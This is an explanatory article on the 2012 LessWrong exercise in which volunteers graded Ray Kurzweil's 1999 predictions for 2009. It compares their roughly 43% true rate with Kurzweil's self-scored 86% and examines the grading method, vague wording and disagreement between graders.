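# The 2012 LessWrong grading of Ray Kurzweil's predictions for 2009

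## Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 and the score he gave himself

The LessWrong grading of Ray Kurzweil's predictions set out in late 2012 to assess how much of what the American inventor wrote in 1999 about 2009 had come true. Nine volunteers judged short statements from his book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. The organiser, Stuart Armstrong, reported in *Assessing Kurzweil: the results* (2013) that about 43% of their verdicts were on the true side and 46% on the false side. Kurzweil had scored himself 86% correct.

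Armstrong was a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford University centre that studied humanity's long-term prospects. He and Sotala had already collected 95 predictions of when artificial intelligence would arrive, in *How We're Predicting AI*, and found that the experts contradicted one another. He posted the results of the Kurzweil grading and sought volunteers for it on LessWrong, an online forum whose members discuss reasoning, forecasting and AI. Kurzweil interested him as a test case because dated predictions leave a track record, which Armstrong thought was better evidence than credentials.

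Two counts of the same pages gave 86% and 43%, a wider gap than there should be. The difference is due partly to how Kurzweil wrote those pages and partly to how he later interpreted them.

### The chapter on 2009

Kurzweil was an engineer and businessman before he was a forecaster. John Rennie, a former editor in chief of *Scientific American*, wrote in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* that Kurzweil invented the first scanner that could read print in any typeface, built a reading machine for the blind, developed commercial speech recognition and won the National Medal of Technology. Kurzweil took up forecasting to time his own projects. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) explained that most inventions fail because they reach the market too early or too late, so he gathered data on the pace of technology. From this data he drew his "law of accelerating returns",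 which holds that the capacity of information technologies, and the amount of it that a given sum buys, grow exponentially and are barely affected by wars and recessions. He added that it remains unpredictable which company or technical standard will win.

*The Age of Spiritual Machines* describes the world in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. The chapter on 2009 is about a dozen pages long, and the blogger Charles Johnson reproduced it in Rad Geek People's Daily's *Claim Chowder* (2009) on the last day of that year. The first section opens with "It is now 2009," and Kurzweil writes mostly in the present tense from there, under ten headings that run from the computer itself through education, business and warfare to philosophy. He attaches no probabilities and few figures to his predictions. Instead, he writes that people read books on screens "routinely", that translating telephones are "commonly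 used" and that "most" users keep a server at home, but he never says how many people it takes to make a practice common or routine.

The predictions differ in kind. A survey could refute "The majority of text is created using continuous speech recognition." Whether "Warfare is dominated by unmanned intelligent airborne devices" came true depends on what "dominated" means. "Privacy has emerged as a primary political issue" would be hard to prove false in almost any recent year. "Local roads, though, are still predominantly conventional" predicts that something will not change. It qualifies the much bolder claim just before it, that drivers on long-distance highways can sit back while the road guides the car.

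Kurzweil gives a derivation only for his hardware forecasts, not for claims such as what people would wear or how they would write. In a note to the chapter, he starts from a 1998 personal computer that performs 150 million instructions per second and costs about $1,000. Doubling every twelve months for eleven years multiplies this by 2,048, to roughly 300 billion. He cuts the figure to 100 billion because an instruction accomplishes less than what he calls a calculation. He also considers neural computers, machines specialised for simulating networks of neurons, which performed 1 billion calculations per second per $1,000 in 1997. Twelve doublings bring them to about 4 trillion. If a quarter of the computing in 2009 is neural, $1,000 buys about a trillion calculations per second, which is the forecast in the chapter. The most powerful supercomputers were 20,000 times as powerful as a personal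 computer, so he forecast that they would reach 20 million billion calculations per second, which he equated with the capacity of the human brain.

The chapter ends with a dialogue in which Kurzweil asks Molly, an imaginary reader speaking from 2009, how his predictions have turned out. She answers, "Not very well," and says the translating telephones keep making mistakes. She tells him he understated the progress against cancer, because new drugs have eliminated most forms of it as a major killer. Kurzweil replies that he was not willing to predict that. Rennie called this "having it both ways". Anyone who scores the book has to decide whether Molly's reports count as predictions.

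### From 102 of 108 to 127 of 147

Before 2009 was over, Daniel Lyons wrote in *Newsweek* that many of the predictions had turned out "wildly, laughably wrong". io9's *Can Ray Kurzweil’s Rosy Predictions Stand Up To Fact-Checking?* quoted the passage. In January 2010 Michael Anissimov, who wrote the blog Accelerating Future and seems to have admired Kurzweil, listed seven predictions for 2009 that looked like failures. Kurzweil replied that month that he had made 108 predictions and that 102 of them were entirely or essentially correct, figures that Rennie recorded in IEEE Spectrum. He promised a prediction-by-prediction analysis and gave it in the essay dated October 2010, with different totals.

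| Kurzweil's verdict | January 2010 | October 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Entirely correct | 89 | 115 |
| Essentially correct | 13 | 12 |
| Partially correct | 3 | 17 |
| About ten years off | 2 | no such category |
| Wrong | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 108 | 147 |
| Entirely or essentially correct | 102 (94.4%) | 127 (86.4%) |

Nine months later, Kurzweil counted 39 more predictions in the same book. He rated 26 more predictions entirely correct and 14 more partially correct, and the larger share of partial successes lowered his score by eight points. Armstrong later counted 172 statements in the chapter.

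Kurzweil produced both scores himself. In January 2010 he told Anissimov that he was writing the analysis himself, and in the essay he uses phrases such as "I review" and "By my calculation". *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014) nevertheless states that he had commissioned investigations into his own performance. The misunderstanding may go back to March 2012, when the *Forbes* writer Alex Knapp called the predictions mostly inaccurate and Kurzweil replied by recommending a "detailed and carefully researched 148 page report". The New Atlantis complained that he had not mentioned being its author. But later in the same reply, much of which survives in 33rd Square's *Ray Kurzweil Defends His Predictions* (2012), he refers to "my report" and explains why he rated one item as wrong. The 2014 paper treated the scores as self-grades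 anyway, on the ground that a commissioned assessment deserves no more trust unless the assessor is clearly independent.

### "Essentially correct"

In January 2010 Kurzweil used his second category, "essentially correct", for predictions that would come true within a few years. In the October essay he applied it to 12 predictions that were "likely to come true in the next year or couple of years", so the grade was partly a forecast. When he answered Knapp in 2012, he defined it as a prediction that came true in 2010 or 2011, and the number was still 12.

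Kurzweil's defence is that the book dated its predictions by decade, so a development placed in 2009 rather than 2019 is roughly on time if it arrives in 2011. He adds that his critics say he is off by decades or centuries, or that the development will never happen, not that he is off by two years. His example is his $20,000 bet against the computing pioneer Mitchell Kapor that before the end of 2029 a computer will pass the Turing test, which requires holding a conversation that a judge cannot tell from a human's. In a film Kurzweil made, the machine fails in 2029 and passes in 2033. He concedes that Kapor would win the money, but asks whose vision of the future would have been right.

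That is a reasonable thing to say about the Turing test. It is less convincing for smaller computers and better displays, which few people in 1999 thought impossible, so the value of a forecast lay mostly in its date. It also fits poorly with Kurzweil's stated reason for forecasting, which was to time products. As Rennie pointed out in IEEE Spectrum, a company that had built its plans on self-driving cars or widespread speech translation could have been in trouble. The allowance also did not cover everything Kurzweil described as a near miss. Lyons had noted that the fastest supercomputer of 2009 had only just passed one petaflop (a million billion operations per second), when Kurzweil's book had predicted twenty. In response, Kurzweil cited IBM's 20-petaflop Sequoia, which was due to begin operation in 2012.

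The grace period accounts for little of Kurzweil's score. If he had not counted the 12 predictions that came true late, he would have scored 115 of 147, or 78%. Armstrong's instructions, in *Assessing Kurzweil: the gory details* (2013), also gave predictions until 2011 to come true, so lateness cannot explain why his volunteers gave Kurzweil a much lower score.

### How Kurzweil read his own sentences

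Some of Kurzweil's verdicts are hard to fault. For "Individuals primarily use portable computers", he cites the research firm iSuppli, which counted 38.6 million laptops and 38.5 million desktops sold worldwide in the third quarter of 2008, the first time laptops had led. His verdicts are less convincing when they depend on how loosely an ordinary word is read.

*Newsweek* listed Kurzweil's prediction that "Most portable computers do not have keyboards" as false. Kurzweil objected in a letter, which Foresight Institute's *Kurzweil responds to Newsweek* excerpted, and later marked the prediction correct. He says he meant devices that make calls, reach the web, monitor the body and give directions, and that most music players, cameras, phones and game players have no alphanumeric keyboard. The chapter partly supports this reading, because the prediction comes soon after a passage about computers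 that people carry on their bodies. But he counted laptops when he judged whether portable computers had overtaken desktops. Both predictions are true if "portable computer" covers all these devices, but the keyboard prediction is false if the term means only laptops. A reader in 1999 would probably not have taken it to include a camera.

In the same chapter, Kurzweil predicted that personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry such as wristwatches, rings, earrings", and he marks this correct too. His evidence includes health monitors woven into undergarments, running shoes with a microprocessor in the sole, and a VDC Research estimate that about 500 million processors went into wearable products in 2009. He also cites phones in shirt pockets, music players clipped to sleeves, and a jacket with up to 24 hidden pockets for gadgets. The shoes do contain an embedded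 computer, but a phone in a pocket is only carried, and phones are what made the practice common. Kurzweil also predicted that people would typically have at least a dozen networked computers on and around their bodies. He counts the machines on a person's desk as well as those in the pockets, notes that one device may contain several computers, gets "close to a dozen", and rates the prediction "essentially correct".

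By contrast, Kurzweil reads his prediction about displays that project images onto the eye strictly. He says it never claimed that such displays would be the majority, "or even common", and that the US Army used some while Brother and NEC had consumer models in Japan. He is right about the wording, since the chapter says only that displays built into eyeglasses "are also used". But his own note to that passage says that the Seattle company Microvision already had such a display and sold it mainly to the military for pilots. If military use is enough, the prediction was already true when he wrote it. Only the consumer models would have been news to a reader in 1999.

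### What the critics objected to

Kurzweil's main complaint was selection bias. He wrote that one commentator had listed three accurate predictions and five false ones, and had passed over nearly all of the 127 that Kurzweil counted as accurate. This is a sound objection to any failure rate drawn from such a list, since seven predictions picked because they failed cannot show how accurate the other hundred were. But Anissimov wanted Kurzweil to admit to some particular errors, and successes elsewhere do not make those seven predictions correct.

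Rennie, who wrote late in 2010 and had only the January tally to go on, thought the deeper problem was how loosely the predictions could be interpreted. He argued in IEEE Spectrum that most of them have "so many loopholes that they border on the unfalsifiable". His main example is a 2005 talk in which Kurzweil said that computers would disappear by 2010. Taken literally, this is absurd, and if it means that phones and other small devices would take over the work of computers, that was already happening when he spoke. Rennie also pointed out that Kurzweil rejects literal readings as "myopic" but relies on his exact wording when that helps him. The predictions about keyboards and eye displays are good examples of this.

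Kurzweil interpreted his prediction about three-dimensional chips, which stack circuits in layers, very loosely. The book said they would be "commonly used" in 2009, and in January 2010 he maintained that "many if not most" semiconductors were of this kind. Rennie countered with a forecast from a market survey that they would reach about a quarter of the memory market and 6% of the rest by 2015. In his essay, Kurzweil narrowed his claim to image sensors and microscopic mechanical devices, and quoted a forecast that the main stacking technique would reach 6% of the whole market by 2015. He still insisted that the prediction was not false.

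At least some of the chapter's predictions were falsifiable. Kurzweil himself marked three as wrong and gave partial credit to 17. He counted self-driving cars among the failures because the technology was still experimental. He added that even the "wrong" predictions "were not all wrong".

Johnson, the blogger who reproduced the chapter, complained instead in Rad Geek People's Daily about how much Kurzweil had failed to foresee. People did come to book travel online, but they used plain websites rather than talking to an animated agent. People's energy that decade went into blogs, Craigslist and Flickr, which needed little advanced technology. The percentage of predictions that came true does not measure such omissions.

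In their March 2012 exchange, Knapp examined 12 of Kurzweil's predictions and found most of them wrong. After the dot-com crash and the financial crisis, he called the prediction of continued economic expansion "Wrong in every way". Kurzweil replied in *Forbes* by citing his own assessment of all 147 predictions. Knapp had judged the speech recognition prediction "not even close", but Kurzweil stood by his rating of "partially correct". 33rd Square records that he pointed to people dictating messages to their phones, which he called very common. The book had predicted that most text would be produced by dictation. Readers could choose between a critic's short selection and a complete count by Kurzweil, whose own reputation was at stake. Armstrong was dissatisfied with the accuracy ratings he had found online and decided to make his own.

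## How the predictions were divided and graded

In 2012 Armstrong, working alone at first, counted 63 prediction paragraphs in Kurzweil's chapter on 2009, many of which made several claims. He drew ten at random and graded them before looking at how Kurzweil had graded himself.

### Ten paragraphs

Armstrong read the ten predictions strictly and gave no credit for near misses. He argued that a prediction in a published book is a form of communication, so if Kurzweil meant something other than what he wrote, the fault is Kurzweil's. Armstrong was lenient only about dates, accepting any prediction that had come true by the end of 2011.

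One of the ten paragraphs contains the prediction about dictated text and a second claim, that speech recognition software is far more accurate than human transcribers. Armstrong found no figures on the first claim, but keyboards were everywhere and he had never seen anyone dictate a document of any length. The second claim was wrong according to an assessment by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which rated the software much less accurate than people. He marked the paragraph false.

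He also marked the paragraph on intelligent roads false. Because it said that local roads would remain conventional, he took it to mean that intelligent highways would be common over long distances, and he did not think a few experimental self-driving cars met that standard.

Armstrong found the paragraph on the underclass harder to grade. Kurzweil had predicted that the underclass would stay the same size. It had probably grown if measured by relative income, because inequality had risen, but probably shrunk if measured by education, because more people were graduating. Armstrong did not accept these opposite results as evidence that it was stable. Kurzweil would probably have been wrong if he had named his measure in 1999, and Armstrong wrote, "Ambiguity does not make a false statement true." However, another claim in the paragraph had come true and a third was almost impossible to check,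 so he left the whole paragraph undecided.

His final count was five paragraphs true to some extent (two only weakly), four false to some extent (two only weakly) and one undecided.

### What ten verdicts can show

Ten paragraphs make a small sample, so Armstrong worked out which success rates they were compatible with. Let p be the probability that any one of Kurzweil's predictions comes true, and assume that the predictions succeed or fail independently of one another. Before looking at the verdicts, treat every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. Armstrong gave the undecided paragraph even odds of being true or false. There are then two cases, six true and four false or five true and five false, and the probability of each value of p is proportional to their sum:

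p⁶(1 − p)⁴ + p⁵(1 − p)⁵ = p⁵(1 − p)⁴ × [p + (1 − p)] = p⁵(1 − p)⁴

The bracket equals 1, so the result is the same as if Armstrong had left out the undecided paragraph and graded only the other nine. The mean of this distribution is (5 + 1)/(9 + 2) = 6/11, or 54.5%. Armstrong thought this was an excellent record for a decade that included the September 11 attacks and a severe recession.

The distribution is wide, with a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points, but Kurzweil's self-grade of 86% still lies at about its 99th percentile. Armstrong then graded more generously, changing a doubtful verdict on virtual reality from false to true and counting the undecided paragraph as true. With seven successes out of ten, 86% was still at the 94th percentile.

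This calculation makes an unlucky draw an unlikely explanation of the gap, but it cannot rule out a harsh judge because it assumes every verdict is correct. The result also depends on the two-year grace period. One of the five successes missed 2009 and came true during those two years. Without the grace period, there would have been four successes and five failures, and the mean would have fallen to 5/11, or 45.5%.

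### The same ten, graded again

LessWrong readers also graded the ten paragraphs and were mostly harsher on Kurzweil. One put his success rate at 10–20%. Another gave him 4 out of 10 and thought that was generous.

The first of these readers, who had not looked anything up, identified the main cause as a difference in standards. Armstrong would call a paragraph weakly true if most of it was sound, but this reader wanted every part to be basically right and expected Kurzweil to score higher if someone graded each sentence separately. The second reader objected to wrong details. Kurzweil predicted that students would use a stylus, but they were using their fingers, and he expected the road to steer the car, while engineers were building that intelligence into the car itself.

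Kurzweil's paragraph on cables shows how much the grading standards differed. He wrote that cables were disappearing and that pointing devices, microphones, displays, printers and "the occasional keyboard" communicated by short-range wireless. A third reader judged the five devices separately and found him right about microphones, wrong about displays and mostly wrong about the other three. Although his own office was full of cables, Armstrong had called the paragraph weakly true because wireless equipment was spreading. Kurzweil had marked it correct, arguing that he never said the cables were already gone.

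Another reader defended requiring every claim in a paragraph to be right, arguing that the claims are joined by "and", so one false claim makes the whole paragraph false. The logic is sound, but it makes the score depend on how many claims Kurzweil put in a paragraph, and it penalizes a forecaster for adding detail even if most of the detail is correct. Armstrong was surprised by the criticism because he had thought he was being too severe, and he took the disagreement as a sign of how subjective the whole exercise was.

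The readers also improved his scale. He had named the middle grades "partially true" and "partially false", but some readers pointed out that "partially false" could sound like the better grade, so he replaced "partially" with "weakly".

### 172 statements and nine graders

Armstrong concluded that a larger exercise needed more than one judge and smaller units to grade. He rewrote the predictions as 172 short statements, an average of 2.7 for each of the 63 paragraphs, and advertised for volunteers on LessWrong and on Reddit's futurology forum. The volunteers were to research each statement, on the web or elsewhere, and then give a verdict. He hoped to have results for a conference in December 2012.

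People replied in public with how many statements they would grade, usually ten or twenty. One warned that he had found a later book by Kurzweil thoroughly wrongheaded and expected few of the predictions to have come true. Another did not volunteer because he already had a mildly negative opinion of Kurzweil's forecasting. Armstrong reported in *Assessing Kurzweil* that eighteen people volunteered and nine returned grades. Losing half is not unusual for unpaid work done by email, but it means the graders were people interested enough in the subject to finish.

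Armstrong gave each volunteer the numbers 1 to 172 in a separate random order and asked them to work down the list. Because the order was random, even an unfinished list was a random sample of the whole chapter. If all the volunteers had started at statement 1 and stopped when they ran out of time or patience, the opening pages on computers would have received most of the grades and the later ones on warfare and medicine hardly any. If they had chosen their own statements, they might have picked the easiest to settle. The lists also overlapped by chance, so several people judged the same statement and their agreement could be measured, as one commenter had urged.

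The nine graders produced 531 grades, about three per statement. The least active grader judged ten statements, while Olivia Schaefer judged all 172, nearly a third of the total grades. Armstrong found only three departures from the assigned order, such as a grader judging statement 36 instead of 38. He thought they were accidental and kept the grades.

The grades were 1 for true, 2 for weakly true, 3 for cannot decide, 4 for weakly false and 5 for false. The middle grade differs in kind from the others, because someone who finds a statement half right and someone who has found no evidence either way could both choose it. "Weakly true" is also ambiguous, since it can mean that a statement is roughly right or that it is probably right. Comments might have shown what the graders meant, but only about a quarter of the grades had any. Armstrong declined to publish them, saying in the discussion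 under *Assessing Kurzweil* that the graders had not written them for that purpose.

### The seven instructions

Every grader received seven written instructions. Some of them tend to raise Kurzweil's score and others to lower it.

The graders judged each prediction for the United States, unless it said otherwise, and used the same 2011 deadline as the trial. Armstrong thought that Kurzweil had squeezed many of his predictions into a ten-year format, and he wanted to spare the graders from researching too far back. The extra time can only help Kurzweil. One reader had already objected to the later deadline during the trial, arguing that when everyone agrees a technology is coming and the forecast is only ten years out, getting the date right is the only impressive part.

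The sixth instruction, not to penalise a prediction for being trivial, also helps Kurzweil. Under it, "Computers will get faster" counts as true. Armstrong included it because of hindsight bias, the tendency to see a known outcome as more predictable than it was. A prediction that seemed obvious in 2012 may have been daring in 1999, and graders had no reliable way to tell. In his own trial, Armstrong had made an exception for things that were already true when Kurzweil wrote, but the instructions don't include it.

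The second and fourth rules work against Kurzweil. Under the second, a prediction must be something "that allows you to make a profit". Graders were to imagine a person in 1999 who believed the statement and ask whether that person could have done better than someone who did not. A forecast that nobody could have understood at the time fails this test, even if it looks brilliant in hindsight. An obvious prediction can pass, which makes the rule consistent with the one on triviality. Nobody gets rich from knowing that computers will get faster, but a person who disbelieved it in 1999 would have planned badly. A grader who missed this comparison might have marked down the obvious statements anyway.

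Under the fourth instruction, graders could not give predictions the benefit of the doubt. Armstrong's example was "Two mighty towers will fall", which anyone today would connect with September 11, but which could equally have meant the decline of two institutions or a film of Tolkien's *The Two Towers*. Graders had to ask whether someone reading the prediction in 1999 could have foreseen something like the actual event. This rule was the biggest difference between the exercise and Kurzweil's grading of himself. After his own trial, Armstrong read Kurzweil's analysis and found that Kurzweil had interpreted nearly every ambiguous clause in his own favour. Armstrong could not tell whether Kurzweil was twisting the predictions, was subject to hindsight bias, or had meant something different from what he wrote.

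Armstrong thought that the third instruction might be the most important. It told graders to decide what "many", "most" and "routinely" meant by imagining how they would have understood the words in 1999. During the trial, Armstrong had faced the same problem with "ubiquitous", which Kurzweil applied to programs that people talk to in ordinary language. The prediction was false if the word means that most people have such a program, but Armstrong thought it was true if it means that most people know someone who has one. If he had defined the words for everyone, for example "most" as more than half of American adults, the grades would have agreed better, but they would have measured Kurzweil's predictions against Armstrong's definitions. He let the graders interpret the words differently, so the book's vagueness shows up as disagreement between them.

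The fifth instruction was to judge each statement on its own, using its neighbours only as context. If one sentence forecasts a terrorist attack and the next gives an exact death toll, a wrong toll makes the second statement false, however the first is graded. The seventh was to keep to the random order, which favours neither side and is necessary for the sampling.

### The grading on Youtopia

Malo Bourgon meanwhile organised a second grading on Youtopia, a site where volunteers earned points for their work. About five people took part. They had the same statements and instructions as in the first grading, except for the fifth and seventh instructions, and could choose which statements to grade. Nobody could overwrite an existing grade, but anyone could add a second opinion in a separate column. Statement 20, "LUIs are frequently combined with animated personalities" (a LUI is a language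 user interface, a kind of talking program), went missing for reasons Armstrong did not know. According to *Assessing Kurzweil*, the Youtopia graders gave 171 first grades and 33 second opinions.

They therefore covered nearly the whole chapter, as only Schaefer did among the LessWrong graders, but four in five statements each had only one grader. Graders also chose which statements to assess, so if a strict grader happened to take those on education and a lenient one those on warfare, education would look like Kurzweil's weaker subject. People giving second opinions could presumably see the first, so agreement between the two columns is weaker evidence than agreement between graders working separately. Without the fifth instruction, a grader who had just rejected one claim might also have rejected the one next to it.

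Armstrong later gave the Youtopia grades less weight because the exercise was neither randomised nor blinded. His own exercise was randomised, but it was not blinded either, since the LessWrong graders also knew whose predictions they were judging.

### One prediction or two?

The most detailed criticism was about how the text was divided into predictions. One grader cited two neighbouring statements, "Intelligent roads are in use, primarily for long-distance travel" and "Local roads, though, are still predominantly conventional". The grader had marked the first false and the second true, but was uneasy about the second because it seemed trivially true. Counting the statements separately gives Kurzweil one success out of two, whereas the passage counted as a single prediction is a failure, as it was in Armstrong's trial.

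A commenter defended the split on grammatical grounds, arguing that "A, though B" asserts both A and B, and either can be true without the other. In "A, because B", the first claim depends on the second, so counting two failures when both are false is arguably unfair. Another commenter replied that the remark about local roads only clarifies the sentence before it. Saying that intelligent roads are used "primarily" for long distances already implies that most local roads are ordinary, so the second sentence adds almost no information.

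The reply is more convincing as an account of what Kurzweil was telling his readers, but it does not give a workable rule for dividing a book, because someone would have to decide how much each sentence adds to the last. The underlying problem is that a count gives a bold claim and a safe one the same weight. Treating the pair as one prediction does not fix this, because it only discards the safe claim.

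Splitting can also lower Kurzweil's score. If he makes four claims, the last three depend on the first, and the first is wrong, the graders record four failures where Kurzweil might have counted one. His passage on language interfaces comes close to this. Its five sentences say that the interfaces are ubiquitous, that they handle routine business precisely, that they are limited to narrow tasks, that they often come with an animated personality, and that dealing with that personality is like a video call with a real person. Kurzweil counted all five as a single prediction and marked it "partially correct". Armstrong made the fourth sentence a statement of its own. If hardly anyone deals with animated characters, the fourth sentence fails and the fifth probably does too, while the third is an easy success.

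A chain of this kind multiplies successes as readily as failures, so it is not inherently biased against Kurzweil, but it makes the total of 172 predictions look more informative than it is. One commenter noted that a forecaster could make a thousand predictions about computer performance in consecutive minutes, and they would almost certainly all succeed or fail together. Many of Kurzweil's predictions similarly depend on the same growth in computing power.

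Kurzweil also varied what he counted as one prediction. He treated the five sentences on language interfaces as a single prediction, but he counted servers storing people's music and documents as one prediction and the same servers storing virtual reality environments as another. He marked both correct. He also gave himself a separate success for the qualification that the lack of a sense of touch had kept virtual sex out of the mainstream, a statement much like the one about local roads.

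Kurzweil's total of 147 predictions is not far from Armstrong's 172. If he had kept his 127 successes and counted 25 extra predictions as failures, he would still have scored 74%. This is only a rough check because the two lists do not match item by item, but it suggests that how finely the predictions were divided accounts for the smaller part of the gap between the two scores.

### Grading without the name

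Armstrong told his volunteers from the start that the predictions were Kurzweil's. He thought it impractical to find many people who knew technology well but did not know of Kurzweil, and he expected graders to see the name as soon as they searched for evidence. He also thought a fairly famous name would attract more volunteers.

Several readers doubted the first point. One knew many graduate students and self-described geeks but had never heard any of them mention Kurzweil. Readers suggested hiring people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, which psychologists already used for surveys. A few opening questions could screen out workers who knew Kurzweil or knew too little about technology. Others could report whether they had guessed the author. Armstrong promised to look into Mechanical Turk, but he used volunteers who knew the predictions were Kurzweil's.

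Graders' opinions of Kurzweil may influence their grades, because an admirer can interpret a vague statement in a way that makes it true and a sceptic in a way that makes it false. Hiding his name would reduce both biases, but it would not reduce hindsight bias, since graders would still know how 2009 turned out.

Another proposal was to test for vagueness by giving each grader one of two versions of a prediction, either Kurzweil's original, for instance that a technology will be ubiquitous, or its reverse. If the words have a settled meaning and the graders apply it consistently, the shares who call each version true should add up to no more than 100%. The commenter who proposed this expected a higher total, because experiments with horoscopes and psychic readings had shown people agreeing with both a vague statement and its opposite. If 60% accepted the original and 55% the reverse, at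 least 15 points of that agreement would come from the wording and could not be credited to Kurzweil's foresight. Armstrong's graders saw only the original versions.

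## What the graders found and how far they disagreed

The nine LessWrong graders placed Kurzweil's predictions on the false side slightly more often than on the true side. Armstrong and colleagues give the full counts.

| Grade | Number of grades | Share |
|---|---|---|
| True | 146 | 27.5% |
| Weakly true | 82 | 15.4% |
| Cannot decide | 58 | 10.9% |
| Weakly false | 73 | 13.7% |
| False | 172 | 32.4% |
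| Total | 531 | 100% |

The number of "false" grades equals the number of statements by coincidence. The true side received 228 grades, or 42.9%, and the false side 245, or 46.1%. Armstrong's published figure for the true side is 42% because he added the rounded shares, 27% and 15%. Three in five grades were a plain "true" or "false". Kurzweil rated 3 of his 147 predictions, or 2%, as wrong, while the graders chose "false" 32% of the time.

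More generous ways of counting narrow the gap but do not close it. Excluding the 58 undecided grades gives Kurzweil 228 successes out of 473, or 48%. Counting them as successes gives him 54%. Counting the "weakly false" grades as successes too brings him to 68%, with only the 172 "false" grades left as failures. About 100 of those would have to be mistakes for him to reach 86%.

The graders' 43% includes predictions they called "weakly true", but Kurzweil's 86% leaves out the 17 he rated "partially correct". If those two labels mean roughly the same thing, the 43% should be compared with a self-grade of 98% (144 out of 147), which widens the gap.

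The Youtopia graders were harsher. According to *Assessing Kurzweil*, 30% of their 204 grades were on the true side and 57% on the false side, and 41% were a plain "false". Armstrong noted that his own trial was the most favourable to Kurzweil and Youtopia the least. He concluded that Kurzweil "certainly can't claim an accuracy above 50%". No reasonable way of counting comes near 86%, but "certainly" is too strong, since Armstrong's trial gave a mean of 54.5% and the LessWrong grades give 54% if Kurzweil gets credit for the undecided ones.

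### How far the graders disagreed

Olivia Schaefer supplied nearly a third of the LessWrong grades, so she could have skewed the result if she was unusually strict or lenient. Armstrong checked for this by calculating each grader's percentages separately and then averaging the nine sets. This lowered Schaefer's weight from 32% to 11% and raised the weight of a grader who judged only ten statements from 2% to 11%. The results changed by about one percentage point. If Schaefer's percentage for a grade had differed from the others' by ten points, cutting her weight by 21 points should have moved the average by about two. She was probably within about five points of the rest, unless changes in the other graders' weights offset the effect of a larger difference.

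This check does not show whether the graders agreed with one another. A strict grader and a lenient one can cancel out in an average, and two graders can each accept 43% of the statements but choose different ones.

The gap between the two groups is better evidence of how much the score depends on who does the grading. Both groups covered practically the whole chapter, so easier predictions cannot explain why the LessWrong graders scored Kurzweil 13 points higher. The 33 second opinions on Youtopia cannot explain the gap either, because even if all of them were on the false side, only about 36% of the first opinions would have been favourable. Most of the difference must come from the graders or the procedure. Only about five people graded on Youtopia, so one severe judge could have lowered the total considerably. Also, nobody had told the Youtopia graders to judge each statement separately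 from its neighbours.

Each statement received about three grades from the LessWrong group. A commenter under *Assessing Kurzweil* looked at the raw data and had the first impression that these graders disagreed more than the Youtopia graders did on the 33 statements with two grades. The commenter added that disagreement may be easier to notice when there are three or more grades. For example, if each grader independently has an 80% chance of accepting a statement, two graders will agree 68% of the time, but three will be unanimous only 52% of the time.

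A proper measure of agreement would also have to allow for chance, because two people who gave the five grades at random, in the proportions shown in the table, would still match on about 24% of the statements. Armstrong put the anonymised grades online, but the spreadsheet is hard to find today, and nobody appears to have published an agreement statistic based on it. He did calculate the spread when he ran a similar exercise in 2020. For the 2009 predictions, it remains unclear whether the grades split evenly because about half the statements were plainly right and half plainly wrong, or because the graders were divided over most of them. The 43% would mainly reflect Kurzweil's foresight in the first case and his wording in the second.

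### Why Kurzweil's score was so much higher

One commenter under *Assessing Kurzweil* listed reasons why independent graders might reject predictions that Kurzweil counted as correct. The first was that Kurzweil may have expressed himself badly, so that the graders judged something other than what he meant. The commenter thought this would lower his score, because a prediction altered at random by a misunderstanding is more likely to be false than true. Armstrong deliberately wrote the grading instructions so that such misunderstandings would count against Kurzweil.

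Vague wording has a similar effect, because a charitable reader will find a vague prediction basically true and an uncharitable one will find it basically false. Kurzweil was bound to be more charitable to himself than strangers were. The graders' doubts give a rough idea of how much this matters. They gave weak or undecided grades 40% of the time, and counting all of those grades as true produces the 68% above. The other 18 points of the gap must come from statements that graders rejected outright. Vagueness could still explain some of those 18 points, since a grader can confidently reject a vague statement without noticing that it has another reading. For example, a grader who took "portable computer" to mean a laptop would have confidently rejected the prediction that most portable computers lack keyboards.

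The graders may also not have known about new products, or how many people used them. In one clear example from Armstrong's trial, a reader who had never heard of the systems described in a paragraph was about to mark it false, but accepted it because Armstrong had linked to a newspaper article about them. That reader had not looked anything up, so graders who did some research may have made fewer such mistakes. Another commenter thought it "safe to assume" that graders would lean towards "false", partly from ignorance and partly from "defensive pessimism", the habit of expecting little to avoid disappointment or looking foolish. They offered no evidence, and people who volunteer on LessWrong and a futurology forum are probably better informed about technology than most.

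The graders' ignorance was considered the most important explanation on the list to test, because Kurzweil's best objection would be that they had their facts wrong. The proposed test, which nobody seems to have carried out, was to show the graders Kurzweil's arguments for particular predictions and see how many changed their verdicts. His laptop sales figures would probably have persuaded a doubter, but his jacket with 24 pockets probably wouldn't have.

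Kurzweil may instead have overestimated how advanced and widespread the technologies were, and there is more evidence for this. A commenter who had read his analysis said he seemed to call things "typical" when they were just unsurprising, and "common" when they were on sale at all, even if they were expensive and few people had them. During the trial, a LessWrong reader had complained that he treated laboratory work and doomed commercial products as widespread successes. The best example is his claim that many if not most semiconductors were three-dimensional.

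Kurzweil made similar errors outside the chapter. Luu, a software engineer who examined the records of several well-known futurists, argues that Kurzweil tends to "round up" facts to fit his model of accelerating growth. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was increasing by almost half a year every year, and predicted that within ten years it would be increasing by more than a year every year. Luu points out that the actual rate was about 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, and much of the worldwide gain came from poorer countries catching up. This is the same kind of mistake, an overestimate of present conditions that makes a forecast look better, though it does not prove that Kurzweil misjudged any particular technology in 2009.

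The list ends with differences in the scoring rules. Kurzweil and Armstrong divided the text at different points, though this probably explains the smaller part of the gap. They may also have differed in how they read sentences of the form "X is Y". Many of the predictions take this form, which can mean that X is always Y, usually Y, or has been Y at least once. Kurzweil's verdict on displays that project images onto the eye requires only the weakest of these readings. One commenter expected the scoring rules and unclear wording together to matter more than factual mistakes on either side.

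It is hard to separate a factual mistake from a difference over words. Kurzweil and a grader could agree on how many people owned some device and still disagree about whether it was "common". Comparing their reasons would show which kind of disagreement was more frequent. One commenter wanted to do this using the graders' unpublished comments and thought that even a partial comparison might be useful. One of the graders offered to share their own comments, but no result appeared in the discussion.

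### How hard the predictions were

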